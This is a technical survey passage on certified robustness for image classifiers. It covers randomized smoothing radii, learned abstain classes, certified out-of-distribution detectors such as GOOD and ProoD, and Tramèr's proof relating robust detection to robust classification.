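Under this guarantee, any classes can form a set. Affinity robustness adds a list of permitted groups, and the certified set must fit inside one of them. In satellite images, the list might group highways with pastures, which often appear together, but keep other land types separate.

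Leino and Fredrikson report fewer refusals and higher certified accuracy with these guarantees on datasets with many similar or overlapping classes. Part of that gain comes from how success is defined, since a set can be certified without determining which of its labels is correct. Unlike the no-wrong-label certificate, neither version requires the correct label y, so a network can apply the test to new images.

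### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs each copy through a base classifier and outputs the most common label. The Lipschitz bound comes from the noise, so the base classifier can have any architecture.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The winner cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

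R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about −1 for 0.16.

The formula comes from the base classifier that loses votes fastest as the input moves, which Cohen and colleagues show has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. Moving the input by a distance d lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by exactly d/σ for that classifier and by at most d/σ for any other. Similarly, Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by at most d/σ, so the two cannot meet until the input has moved by R. In the terms used for GloRo networks, Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is.

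The radius is the best possible if nothing is known about the base classifier except these probabilities. Nobody can compute them exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this procedure can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ.

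### Why smoothing abstains

Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure can return ABSTAIN, which means something different from a learned abstain class. It means that the sample of noisy copies is too small to tell which label would be most common among infinitely many copies. If the classifier labels 60 of 100 copies cat and 40 dog, the procedure abstains, because a fair coin gives a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. If the counts are 600 and 400, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and the procedure returns cat.

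Drawing more samples therefore reduces these abstentions without changing the network. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A photograph of something outside the list of labels can still get a confident answer if the base classifier consistently gives its noisy copies the same label.

An attacker can exploit this kind of refusal too. A perturbation slightly smaller than R can make the top two labels almost equally likely, and the procedure will then usually abstain. The certificate guarantees only that the same label would win with unlimited samples, and a limited sample may not be enough to identify it.

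### Letting the noisy copies vote to refuse

Smoothing can be combined with learned refusal if the base classifier has abstain classes. The two radii then follow from the standard result. Let the smoothed classifier output an ordinary label only if the base classifier assigns that label to more than half of the noisy copies, and refuse otherwise. Let p_y be the probability that the base classifier assigns the correct label to a noisy copy, and p_k the probability that it assigns the most likely wrong label.

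- The output stays y as long as p_y is above one half, which means that Φ⁻¹(p_y) is above 0. Since Φ⁻¹(p_y) falls by at most d/σ over a distance d, the correct-label radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p_y).
- The output can become k only if p_k rises above one half. Since Φ⁻¹(p_k) rises by at most d/σ, the no-wrong-label radius is −σ·Φ⁻¹(p_k). Other wrong labels start with fewer votes, so they have further to go.

With σ = 0.5, p_y = 0.70 and p_k = 0.05, the correct-label radius is about 0.26 and the no-wrong-label radius is about 0.82. If p_y were 0.40 and p_k were 0.10, the classifier would abstain on the original input, but the no-wrong-label radius would still be about 0.64.

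Suppose a base classifier has two labels and no abstain class, with 80% of the votes for y and 20% for k. Adding an abstain class then takes ten percentage points from y and fifteen from k. The table compares the results, including those of a rule that discards abstentions and picks the ordinary label with the most votes.

| Votes for y and k | Rule | Correct-label radius | No-wrong-label radius |
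|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | More than half | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 70% and 5% | Most votes, refusals discarded | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 70% and 5% | More than half | 0.26 | 0.82 |

Discarding the refusals gives a radius exactly halfway between the two radii of the more-than-half rule. Choosing a rule is like choosing ε in a GloRo network, where a wider band of refusals increases one radius and reduces the other by the same amount. The abstain class itself improves both radii in the second row by removing most of k's votes. Φ⁻¹ is steep near 0, so making a rare wrong vote even rarer adds a lot to the radius.

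The formulas contain only p_y and p_k, so neither the number of abstain classes nor the way refusals divide among them has a direct effect. Several abstain classes could help only by making the base classifier better at refusing the right copies. They could hurt under a rule that treats each one as a separate candidate. If a wrong label gets 40% of the votes and three abstain classes get 20% each, the wrong label wins even though 60% of the votes are to abstain.

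In practice, the certificate needs a lower confidence limit for p_y and an upper one for p_k. The simplest upper limit uses the total share of wrong votes, which is at least as large as the share of any single wrong label. The classifier must also test whether a label really has more than half of the votes, so it will still refuse some inputs because the sample is limited.

### Denoising before the vote

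A smoothed classifier works well only if its base classifier is accurate on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead places a trained denoiser in front of an existing, unchanged classifier. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together serve as the base classifier. The method could protect a commercial image-recognition service whose owner does not share the network, but its results were weaker without access to the network.

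The existing classifier is often unsure about denoised copies. *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers* (Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a rejector that can reject individual copies. The final smoothed classifier does not reject inputs, so these rejections affect only the vote. On CIFAR-10, this considerably improved accuracy on unperturbed images without reducing robustness, especially at medium and high noise levels. If the classifier would have mislabeled most of the doubtful copies, removing them increases the correct label's lead in the vote, which may explain the improvement (see the second row of the table).

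Better denoisers have since raised certified accuracy considerably. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a standard classifier with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. This combination achieved 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needed further training.

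The denoised image still contains an error equal to σ times the difference between the true noise and the diffusion model's estimate of it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the base classifier on the worst of these errors. They started from random noise, adjusted it to make the denoised image as confusing as possible, and then trained the classifier to predict the correct label. The table compares this with the version of Carlini and colleagues' method that fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images.

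| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Certified accuracy, training on the worst errors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 68% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 59% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 22% | 29% |

The ImageNet percentages come from only 100 images, so a six-point gain means six more images. The CIFAR-10 tests used 500 images. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an older method without a denoiser is still slightly ahead, with 63.4%.

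Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, point out that smoothing's guarantee shrinks in the ℓ∞ norm, since one must divide the ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of input values. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes about 2.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and only about 0.33/255 for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image. The CIFAR-10 radius is still large enough to compare with De Palma's network, which certifies 64.43% of images at 2/255. The 62.8% from Hedayatnia and colleagues is close to this, although their guarantee is probabilistic and required 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

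## Out-of-distribution inputs: proving that they stay rejected

The certificates so far apply to pictures that have a correct label. For an OOD input, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier, the only correct output is a rejection, so the certificate must prove that the network rejects every picture within the perturbation radius.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) distinguishes two attacks on a detector. One alters an OOD input until the detector accepts it, and the other alters an ordinary input until the detector rejects it. The paper's example of the first is a self-driving car that should slow down when fog covers the road. If an attacker alters the camera image so that the detector accepts it as a normal road, the car doesn't slow down.

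The two certified designs in this section cover only the first attack. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) argue in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that an imperceptible change should never get an OOD input accepted, but that it is reasonable to reject some altered ordinary pictures because they are so untypical. They also want to avoid the loss of accuracy that usually comes with robustness around ordinary pictures.

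Inputs to a deployed system are not labelled as OOD or in-distribution. If an attacker alters a picture of a shoe, the system receives only the altered picture, but the certificate applies to the original. Researchers therefore compute these certificates on test sets of OOD pictures, and the results may not carry over to kinds of OOD input that the test sets lack.

### Several abstain classes without a certificate

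*Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) adds several abstain classes to an image classifier and trains them on outliers, which are unlabelled pictures from outside the ordinary classes. Most of the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web.

The network first learns the ordinary classes from labelled pictures. It then trains on batches with five outliers for every ordinary picture. Nobody has sorted the outliers into groups, so a simple rule gives each one a target class:

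- If one of the abstain classes has the highest probability of all the classes, it becomes the target.
- Otherwise, the target is an abstain class chosen at random.

The loss is the usual cross-entropy on the ordinary pictures plus five times the cross-entropy on the outliers. An outlier that the network already rejects keeps its class, while one that resembles the ordinary pictures gets a new random target each time, which helps separate it from the real outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) compares this rule to k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels.

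The argument for several abstain classes is that outliers, such as images of brick walls, house numbers or bedrooms, may have little in common. A single abstain class needs one set of output weights that gives all of them a high logit. With several classes, each can cover one group of outliers.

The detection score is the sum of the abstain classes' probabilities, so an input can be rejected even when no single abstain class has the highest probability. Suppose five abstain classes have a probability of 15% each and the label "cat" has 25%. Cat has the highest logit, but the score is 75%, so a detector with a threshold of 50% rejects the picture.

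Researchers usually measure such detectors by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen OOD picture a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random scores give 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, Mohseni and colleagues reached an AUC of 99.18% against SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 93.83% against CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to CIFAR-10's but come from 100 other classes.

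Their evidence that several abstain classes beat one is weak. They tried 14 different numbers of classes on CIFAR-10, from 1 to 50, and the AUC averaged 91.1% with a standard deviation of 0.31 points. No single setting can therefore be more than about 1.1 points from the average, so one class cannot have done much worse than several. The number of classes mattered more on CIFAR-100, where the standard deviation was 5.40 points, but they do not report the result for one class separately.

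The choice of training outliers had a larger effect. Replacing Tiny Images with pictures from ImageNet lowered the average AUC on CIFAR-10 from 97.37% to 90.40%.

None of this protects against an attacker. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) attacked the method by altering OOD images to lower the summed probability of its five abstain classes. At a radius of 8/255, the average AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.04% to 1.01%.

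Chen and colleagues trained a network, ATOM, with a single abstain class and attacks on the outliers, and reported an AUC of 88.94% under the same attack. Meinke and colleagues later retrained ATOM on CIFAR-10 and attacked it more thoroughly. Under these attacks, its AUC was 21.7% against CIFAR-100 and 24.1% against SVHN, at a radius of only 0.01, or about 2.55/255. The original networks did even worse in these tests.

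### GOOD: bounding the confidence around an outlier

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) replaces the attacks in training with interval bounds. Its method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), has no abstain class. The detector rejects a picture when the network's confidence, the probability of its top label, is below a threshold. With ten labels, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, when all ten are equally likely.

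The probability of class i depends only on its leads over the other classes:

p_i = 1 / Σ_j e^(−(z_i − z_j))

Upper bounds on the leads therefore give an upper bound on the confidence. Let U_ij be the highest lead of i over j that IBP allows anywhere in the ball, with U_ii = 0. Then, throughout the ball:

confidence ≤ max over i of [ 1 / Σ_j e^(−U_ij) ]

Suppose the input to the invented network from the first section is an outlier. Without the abstain class, y leads k by h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5, where h1 lies in [1.4, 2.2] and h2 in [0, 0.6]. This lead is at most 1.7, so the probability of y is at most 1/(1 + e^(−1.7)), or 85%. k leads y by at most 0.3, so the probability of k is at most 57%. The confidence therefore cannot exceed 85% in the ball. It is 71% at the original input, and its true maximum in the ball is 82%.

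Training combines cross-entropy on ordinary images with a penalty on outliers. The penalty is log(1 + U²/2), where U is the largest of the bounds U_ij. It reaches 0 only if IBP proves that all the logits are equal throughout the ball. The logarithm reduces the penalty's scale, since U can start out several orders of magnitude larger than the rest of the loss. As in other IBP training, the ball's radius grows gradually.

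The outliers from Tiny Images still include pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after the CIFAR images themselves are removed. This is a problem for the method because a network that must have low confidence around a Tiny Images picture of a dog will also lose confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore apply the full penalty only to the outliers in each batch where that penalty is smallest. For the rest, they penalise confidence only at the picture itself, not throughout the ball around it. GOOD-80 applies the full penalty to 80% of the outliers and GOOD-100 to all of them.

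### Guaranteed AUC

The guaranteed AUC is the probability that a random ordinary picture gets a higher confidence than the upper bound on what an attacker could reach from a random OOD picture.

For example, if three ordinary pictures have confidences of 95%, 80% and 60%, and two OOD pictures have confidences of 70% and 30%, the ordinary picture has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 83%. If the upper bounds for the two OOD pictures are 90% and 50%, the ordinary picture is certain to keep the higher confidence in only four pairs, so the guaranteed AUC is 67%.

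The guaranteed AUC also penalises a detector that rejects everything. Meinke and colleagues count a tie between an ordinary picture and an OOD one as a failure, so a detector that gives all pictures the same low confidence scores 0%. Many programs count a tie as half a success, which would give this useless detector 50% both with and without attacks.

The table shows some of the results for GOOD. The radius limits the change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

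| Ordinary data and version | Radius | Accuracy | OOD test data | AUC without attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GOOD-100 | 0.3 | 98.7% | Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, GOOD-100 | 0.3 | 98.7% | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| SVHN, GOOD-100 | 0.03 | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD-80 | 0.01 | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 42.3% |

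The networks were not trained on any of these OOD test sets, so the guarantees carry over to new kinds of outlier. How well they carry over depends on how much the outliers differ from the ordinary pictures. Letters and digits consist of similar strokes, and a radius of 0.3 allows large changes to them. An attack lowered the AUC for letters to 53.8%, so the true worst case lies between that and the guaranteed 3.3%.

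Training with GOOD loses much less accuracy than training for the correct-label certificate. The IBP network of Gowal and colleagues, trained for a radius of 2/255, classified 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90.1% for GOOD-80 at a slightly larger radius. GOOD only requires the network's output to change little around outliers, so the output can still change quickly around ordinary images, where the network has to distinguish cats from dogs.

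Because of that freedom, GOOD also gives no guarantee for in-distribution images. An attacker may still be able to alter a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it a dog or rejects it.

### ProoD: a separate network for the guarantee

GOOD has to bound the lead of every label over every other label, which means 90 leads for 10 labels and 9,900 for 100. The whole classifier also has to be simple enough for IBP. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

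Their own design, ProoD, gives the two tasks to two networks. One is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a picture x belongs to the ordinary data at all. The other is a classifier, which assumes that it does and chooses a label. If the picture is OOD, all K labels are equally likely. The final probability of label i is therefore:

p(i | x) = p(i | x, in) · p(in | x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(in | x))

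An attacker may be able to push the classifier's probability p(i | x, in) to any value, but never above 1. Substituting 1 gives:

p(i | x) ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p(in | x)

The right-hand side depends only on the discriminator and rises with p(in | x). If IBP proves that p(in | x) is at most q everywhere in the ball, the final confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·q. With ten labels and q = 20%, this bound is 28%, even if the attacker makes the classifier completely certain that an image of a shoe is the digit 7.

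The classifier can be any network, because the proof doesn't require computing bounds through it. Meinke and colleagues used standard deep residual networks. The discriminator has five layers plus pooling, and the proof needs only one bound on its output, however many labels there are.

The first stage of training trains the discriminator, with a loss that uses unaltered ordinary pictures and, for each outlier, IBP's upper bound on the discriminator's logit. The second stage keeps the discriminator's weights fixed and trains the classifier with a loss on the combined probability. The target is the correct label for ordinary pictures and equal probabilities across the classes for outliers. As a result, the classifier is unsure about most unaltered outliers, and the discriminator is needed mainly when an attacker has fooled the classifier.

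The discriminator tends to underestimate the odds that a picture is ordinary, because its training gives outliers the same weight as ordinary pictures. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues add a constant Δ to its logit, which multiplies the estimated odds by e^Δ. They used Δ = 3 for CIFAR-10, which multiplies the odds by about 20. The correction weakens the guarantee. A q of 20%, for example, becomes 83%, which raises the bound on the confidence from 28% to 85%.

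ProoD's second guarantee covers inputs far from all the training data. A ReLU network becomes linear when an input moves far enough in a given direction, and its confidence usually approaches 100%. In ProoD's discriminator, the output weights are all negative and the activations they multiply can't be negative. If any of those activations keeps growing, the logit falls without limit, p(in | x) approaches 0 and the confidence approaches 1/K. This guarantee probably matters less for photographs, whose pixel values are bounded, than for other kinds of data.

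### What the guarantees are worth

Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with the same outliers as ProoD, so the two are easy to compare. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.01. Outlier Exposure is a standard uncertified method that trains a classifier to have low confidence on outliers.

| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100: AUC | CIFAR-100: guaranteed AUC | SVHN: AUC | SVHN: guaranteed AUC |
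|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.91% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| GOOD-80 | 87.39% | 76.7% | 47.1% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| GOOD-100 | 86.96% | 67.8% | 48.1% | 62.6% | 34.9% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 62.9% | 57.1% | 72.6% | 65.6% |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 98.3% | 53.3% |

ProoD is the better design here. Its accuracy is 7.6 points higher than GOOD-80's, and its guaranteed AUC is about the same against CIFAR-100 and higher against SVHN. However, GOOD-80 has stronger guarantees on the other two OOD test sets, with a guaranteed AUC of 72.9% against smooth noise and 70.6% against photographs of classrooms, compared with 38.2% and 58.3% for ProoD.

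ProoD's guaranteed AUC varies widely on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, ProoD labels 77.16% of pictures correctly, but its guaranteed AUC is only 17.3% against CIFAR-10 and 19.7% against SVHN. Restricted ImageNet has nine groups of animals at full resolution. There, ProoD's accuracy is 97.25%, and its guaranteed AUC is 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft.

A better verifier would hardly improve these figures, because when Meinke and colleagues attacked ProoD, its AUC was never more than 1.4 points above the guaranteed AUC. Raising them much would require a discriminator that is better at telling ordinary pictures from outliers.

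In practice, a detector needs a threshold, often set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures. Meinke and colleagues report that neither ProoD nor any other method they tested gives a meaningful guarantee at that threshold. A guaranteed AUC of about 50% may therefore be of little use to someone who must accept at least 95% of ordinary pictures.

GOOD's result on SVHN gives a guarantee even there. Let f be the share of OOD pictures whose upper bound is above the threshold. The 5% of ordinary pictures below the threshold score lower than all of these upper bounds, so at least 5% × f of all pairs of an ordinary and an OOD picture fail. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, only 1.9% of pairs fail, so f is at most 38%. GOOD-100 therefore provably rejects at least 62% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, whatever the attacker does within a radius of 0.03.

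### Smoothing the detection score

Randomized smoothing can also protect a detector. Meinke and colleagues mention earlier work that used it to obtain ℓ2 guarantees, but the resulting detectors were clearly worse than the best ones even without an attack.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses noise but does not provide a certificate. Its method, ROSS, works with an existing classifier and a existing score that is high for ordinary pictures. ROSS computes the score for 25 noisy copies of the input and takes the median. It also measures how much the scores vary, because they tend to be less stable for OOD pictures. If the median is above a cutoff that 95% of ordinary validation pictures exceed, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the scores are more stable.

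The evidence for ROSS comes from PGD attacks. When CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution data and the OOD images were attacked, ROSS raised the average AUC of one existing score from 69.51% to 81.02% at a perturbation size of 2/255, and from 17.86% to 58.81% at 8/255. These attacks targeted the underlying score. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself, and that attack was weaker, but a stronger one may exist.

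More noise makes ROSS more robust but less accurate. With another score, the AUC without an attack was 91.15% at a noise level of 0.025, 84.72% at 0.1 and 58.84% at 0.25.

The smoothing result in the previous section could give the median a certificate. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy scores above the cutoff. Since Φ⁻¹(p) rises by at most d/σ when the input moves an ℓ2 distance d, the true median stays below the cutoff within a radius of −σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The bonus applies only above the cutoff, so it cannot turn a rejection at that cutoff into an acceptance.

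However, 25 copies are too few to certify a useful radius. Even if all 25 score below the cutoff, p could be as high as 24% at 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the certified ℓ2 radius is then about 0.07. For a CIFAR-10 image, this guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.3/255, far below the radii in the attacks.

### A certificate for several OOD classes

GOOD and ProoD have certificates but no explicit abstain classes, while Mohseni and colleagues' network has several abstain classes but no certificate. The certificate of Baharlouei and colleagues can give an OOD detector both, and they name OOD detection as a possible extension of their work.

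Without the correct label y among the allowed classes, their no-wrong-label certificate becomes the condition for OOD inputs from the first section. For every ordinary class k:

min over x′ in B(x, ε) of max( z_a1 − z_k, …, z_aM − z_k ) ≥ 0

By the same argument as for the original certificate, an abstain class then wins at every point in the ball, apart from possible ties.

The condition is stricter than the original one. In the invented network with one abstain class, the proof that k never wins relied on y outscoring k where h2 was small. If the same input is an outlier, y is also a wrong answer, and the certificate correctly fails because the network outputs y at the unperturbed input.

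The mixture-weight algorithm still works, with weights on only the M abstain classes. With one abstain class, there are no weights to choose, and the condition is an ordinary robustness certificate with "reject" as the correct label.

Several abstain classes could help in two ways. They can specialise in different kinds of outlier, as in Mohseni and colleagues' method. A single class may then score highest throughout each ball, so the proof needs no mixing. Different classes can also score highest in different parts of the same ball, and then the proof needs the mixture weights. The first way seems more likely to matter at small radii, where all the images in a ball look alike.

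The training loss for an outlier also carries over. Let b_k be the best mixture bound against the ordinary class k. The loss is

L = log( 1 + Σ over k of e^(−b_k) )

where the sum now includes all K ordinary classes. This loss also bounds the summed score that Mohseni and colleagues use. At every point in the ball, the highest abstain logit leads each ordinary class k by at least b_k. The total probability of the abstain classes is therefore at least 1/(1 + Σ e^(−b_k)), which equals e^(−L). With ten ordinary classes and every b_k equal to 5, the summed score stays above 93% throughout the ball. If every b_k is 0, the bound is only 9%, even though an abstain class still wins or ties everywhere. These bounds would be enough to compute a guaranteed AUC for the network.

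Neither the published experiments on GOOD and ProoD nor those of Chen and colleagues test this certificate. The closest method in their comparison is ROWL, which allows several background classes for OOD inputs and trains them against attacks. Chen and colleagues ran it with only one background class and without a certificate, and its AUC on CIFAR-10 under attack was 49.49%.

A first experiment could put the abstain classes in ProoD's discriminator instead of the classifier. The discriminator would have one class for all ordinary pictures and M abstain classes, so each outlier would need only one mixture bound, b, instead of K bounds. The probability that the picture is ordinary would be at most 1/(1 + e^b) throughout the ball, and ProoD's formula would then bound the final confidence. The classifier could stay as large and accurate as before.

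The gain might be small, because the discriminator's hidden layers can already combine different kinds of outlier into one output. Training could also leave some abstain classes unused, as it did in the networks of Baharlouei and colleagues. Mohseni and colleagues' rule for choosing targets does not prevent this, since an abstain class that already scores highest on most outliers remains their target.

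## Does a reject option make robustness easier?

Rejection is the only correct output for an OOD input, but for an altered picture of a cat it is a compromise. Abstain classes are worth having for such pictures only if rejection is easier to guarantee than the correct label. Tramèr proved that, if computing time is ignored, it is easier by only a factor of two in the perturbation radius.

His theorem uses robust risk with detection, which requires a classifier to label the original picture correctly and give no wrong label to any version within the radius. In this section, a detector is any classifier that can refuse, and it is robust at ε on a picture if it meets both requirements with radius ε. A classifier that cannot refuse is robust at ε/2 if it correctly labels every version of the picture within ε/2.

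### From a detector to a classifier

Given a detector, the following classifier never refuses:

1. Run the detector on the incoming picture x̂. If it outputs a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search within ε/2 of x̂ for a picture that the detector accepts, and copy its label.
3. If there is no such picture, output a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on an original x with label y, and x̂ lies within ε/2 of x. If the detector labels x̂, the label must be y. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted picture within ε/2 of x̂, because x is one. Any such picture x′ is within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so its label is also y.

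The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 wherever the detector is robust at ε. Its standard error is no higher than the detector's, since it keeps every label the detector gives an unaltered image.

For example, let pictures be points on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. The detector outputs cat below 1 and dog from 9 upwards, and it refuses everything in between. It is robust at distance 8, since moving the cat by up to 8 never reaches the dog region. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector refuses. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, finds only cats among the accepted points and outputs cat. Over the whole line, the classifier outputs cat below 5 and dog from 5 upwards.

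### From a classifier to a detector

The converse builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within ε/2 of it, and otherwise outputs the classifier's label. In the example on the line, this turns the classifier with its boundary at 5 back into the original detector, which accepts only points below 1 and points at or above 9.

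Suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 on x. Every picture within ε/2 of x then gets the label y, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. The detector could also accept some x̂ within ε of x with a wrong label k only if every picture within ε/2 of x̂ got the label k. That is impossible, because the midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both and would need both labels.

In this direction, the detector rejects or mislabels every original input on which the classifier is not robust, so the detector's standard error equals the classifier's robust error at ε/2.

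Tramèr compares the classifier's search to decoding a message with errors. For example, a sender might repeat each bit five times, so that 0 becomes 00000 and 1 becomes 11111. The receiver can then detect up to four flipped bits in a string, but can correct at most two by majority vote. Original pictures correspond to the two valid strings, and altered pictures to strings with errors.

The code also shows a gap in the theorem as stated. Tramèr allows any metric, but the converse needs a midpoint between any two points. Majority voting is robust at a distance of 2.5, since that allows only two flips. But the detector built from it accepts 11111 as a 1 even if the sender meant 00000, because no string lies halfway between the two. Midpoints always exist under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, so the converse holds for them.

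### Slow to run, but no extra data

Neither construction is practical as it stands, because searching a ball around an input to a deep network is an intractable optimisation problem. When building a classifier from a robust detector, an incomplete search can fail to find a label, but any label it finds is correct. A detector that relies on an incomplete search can accept an adversarial example because the search missed a differently labelled neighbour.

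A certified classifier avoids that second danger because the detector can reject any input whose certificate fails, as Wong and Kolter's 2018 detector did. The midpoint argument improves that detector's guarantee. If the detector correctly labels an original input using certificates of radius r, no attack within 2r can get a wrong label accepted. GloRo networks apply the same rejection rule using Lipschitz bounds. The GloRo network with a verified error of 41.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore has a robust risk with detection of at most 41.6% at 72/255.

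Both constructions leave the trained network unchanged and alter only how it processes incoming images. They need no further training data, which is what "same sample complexity" means here. Tramèr considers this important because evidence suggests that data limits robustness more than computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new ones. A robust detector would therefore imply a surprisingly good classifier, even if it were slow.

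Limits that hold for all classifiers, however slow, imply limits for detectors. If no classifier with a given standard error can achieve a robust error below β at ε, then no detector with that standard error can achieve a robust risk with detection below β at 2ε. (Tramèr gives the detector's radius as ε/2, which does not follow from the theorem.) Results showing that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not imply the same for detectors.

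Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove that for classification, detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent tasks, even when both sides have limited computing resources. They also prove that the two are not equivalent for generative tasks, where one input can have many valid answers. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a generative task on which computation after the input arrives provably improves robustness, under cryptographic assumptions. This result weakens the general idea that more computation cannot improve robustness, but it doesn't provide a way to make image classifiers more robust.

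### Checking fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, which made 16 claims on three datasets. He compared each detector's claimed accuracy at ε with that of the most robust classifier known at ε/2. A higher claimed accuracy implied a new record for robust classification, which none of the papers had mentioned.

Most papers did not report robust risk with detection, so he bounded it from above by adding three error rates: originals wrongly flagged, adversarial examples missed and originals mislabelled. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The claimed robust accuracy may be higher, because the sum can count the same picture more than once.

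The table shows seven of the 16 claims.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Claimed robust accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

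The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known one. Tramèr describes these classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which fits most of them, but three exceeded it by seven points or less. One MNIST claim allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a 3 with an 8.

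The theorem cannot prove any of these claims false, since a detector might be a breakthrough in classification. But most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the defences. The check takes a few minutes and needs no new attack, so it seems worth doing for any new detector.

### Certified detectors and classifiers

Certified results allow a cleaner comparison because weak attacks cannot inflate them. The best certified classifier of the time had a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, which implies a detector with 39% at 8/255. The 2021 network with one abstain class reached 37% at 8/255. At 16/255, the figures were 33% for the implied detector and 32% for the network. Tramèr also describes the gap at 8/255 as "within 3%", which fits the network's verified error of 63.63% better than it fits the rounded 37%.

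The comparison may make the abstain class look better than it is, because its certificates can include pictures on which the network abstains before any attack. However, at the 8/255 setting the network correctly labels 44.4% of unaltered pictures, whereas the implied detector labels only the 39% that have certificates. Learning when to abstain therefore improved accuracy on unaltered pictures, but not the robust accuracy that abstention was supposed to improve.

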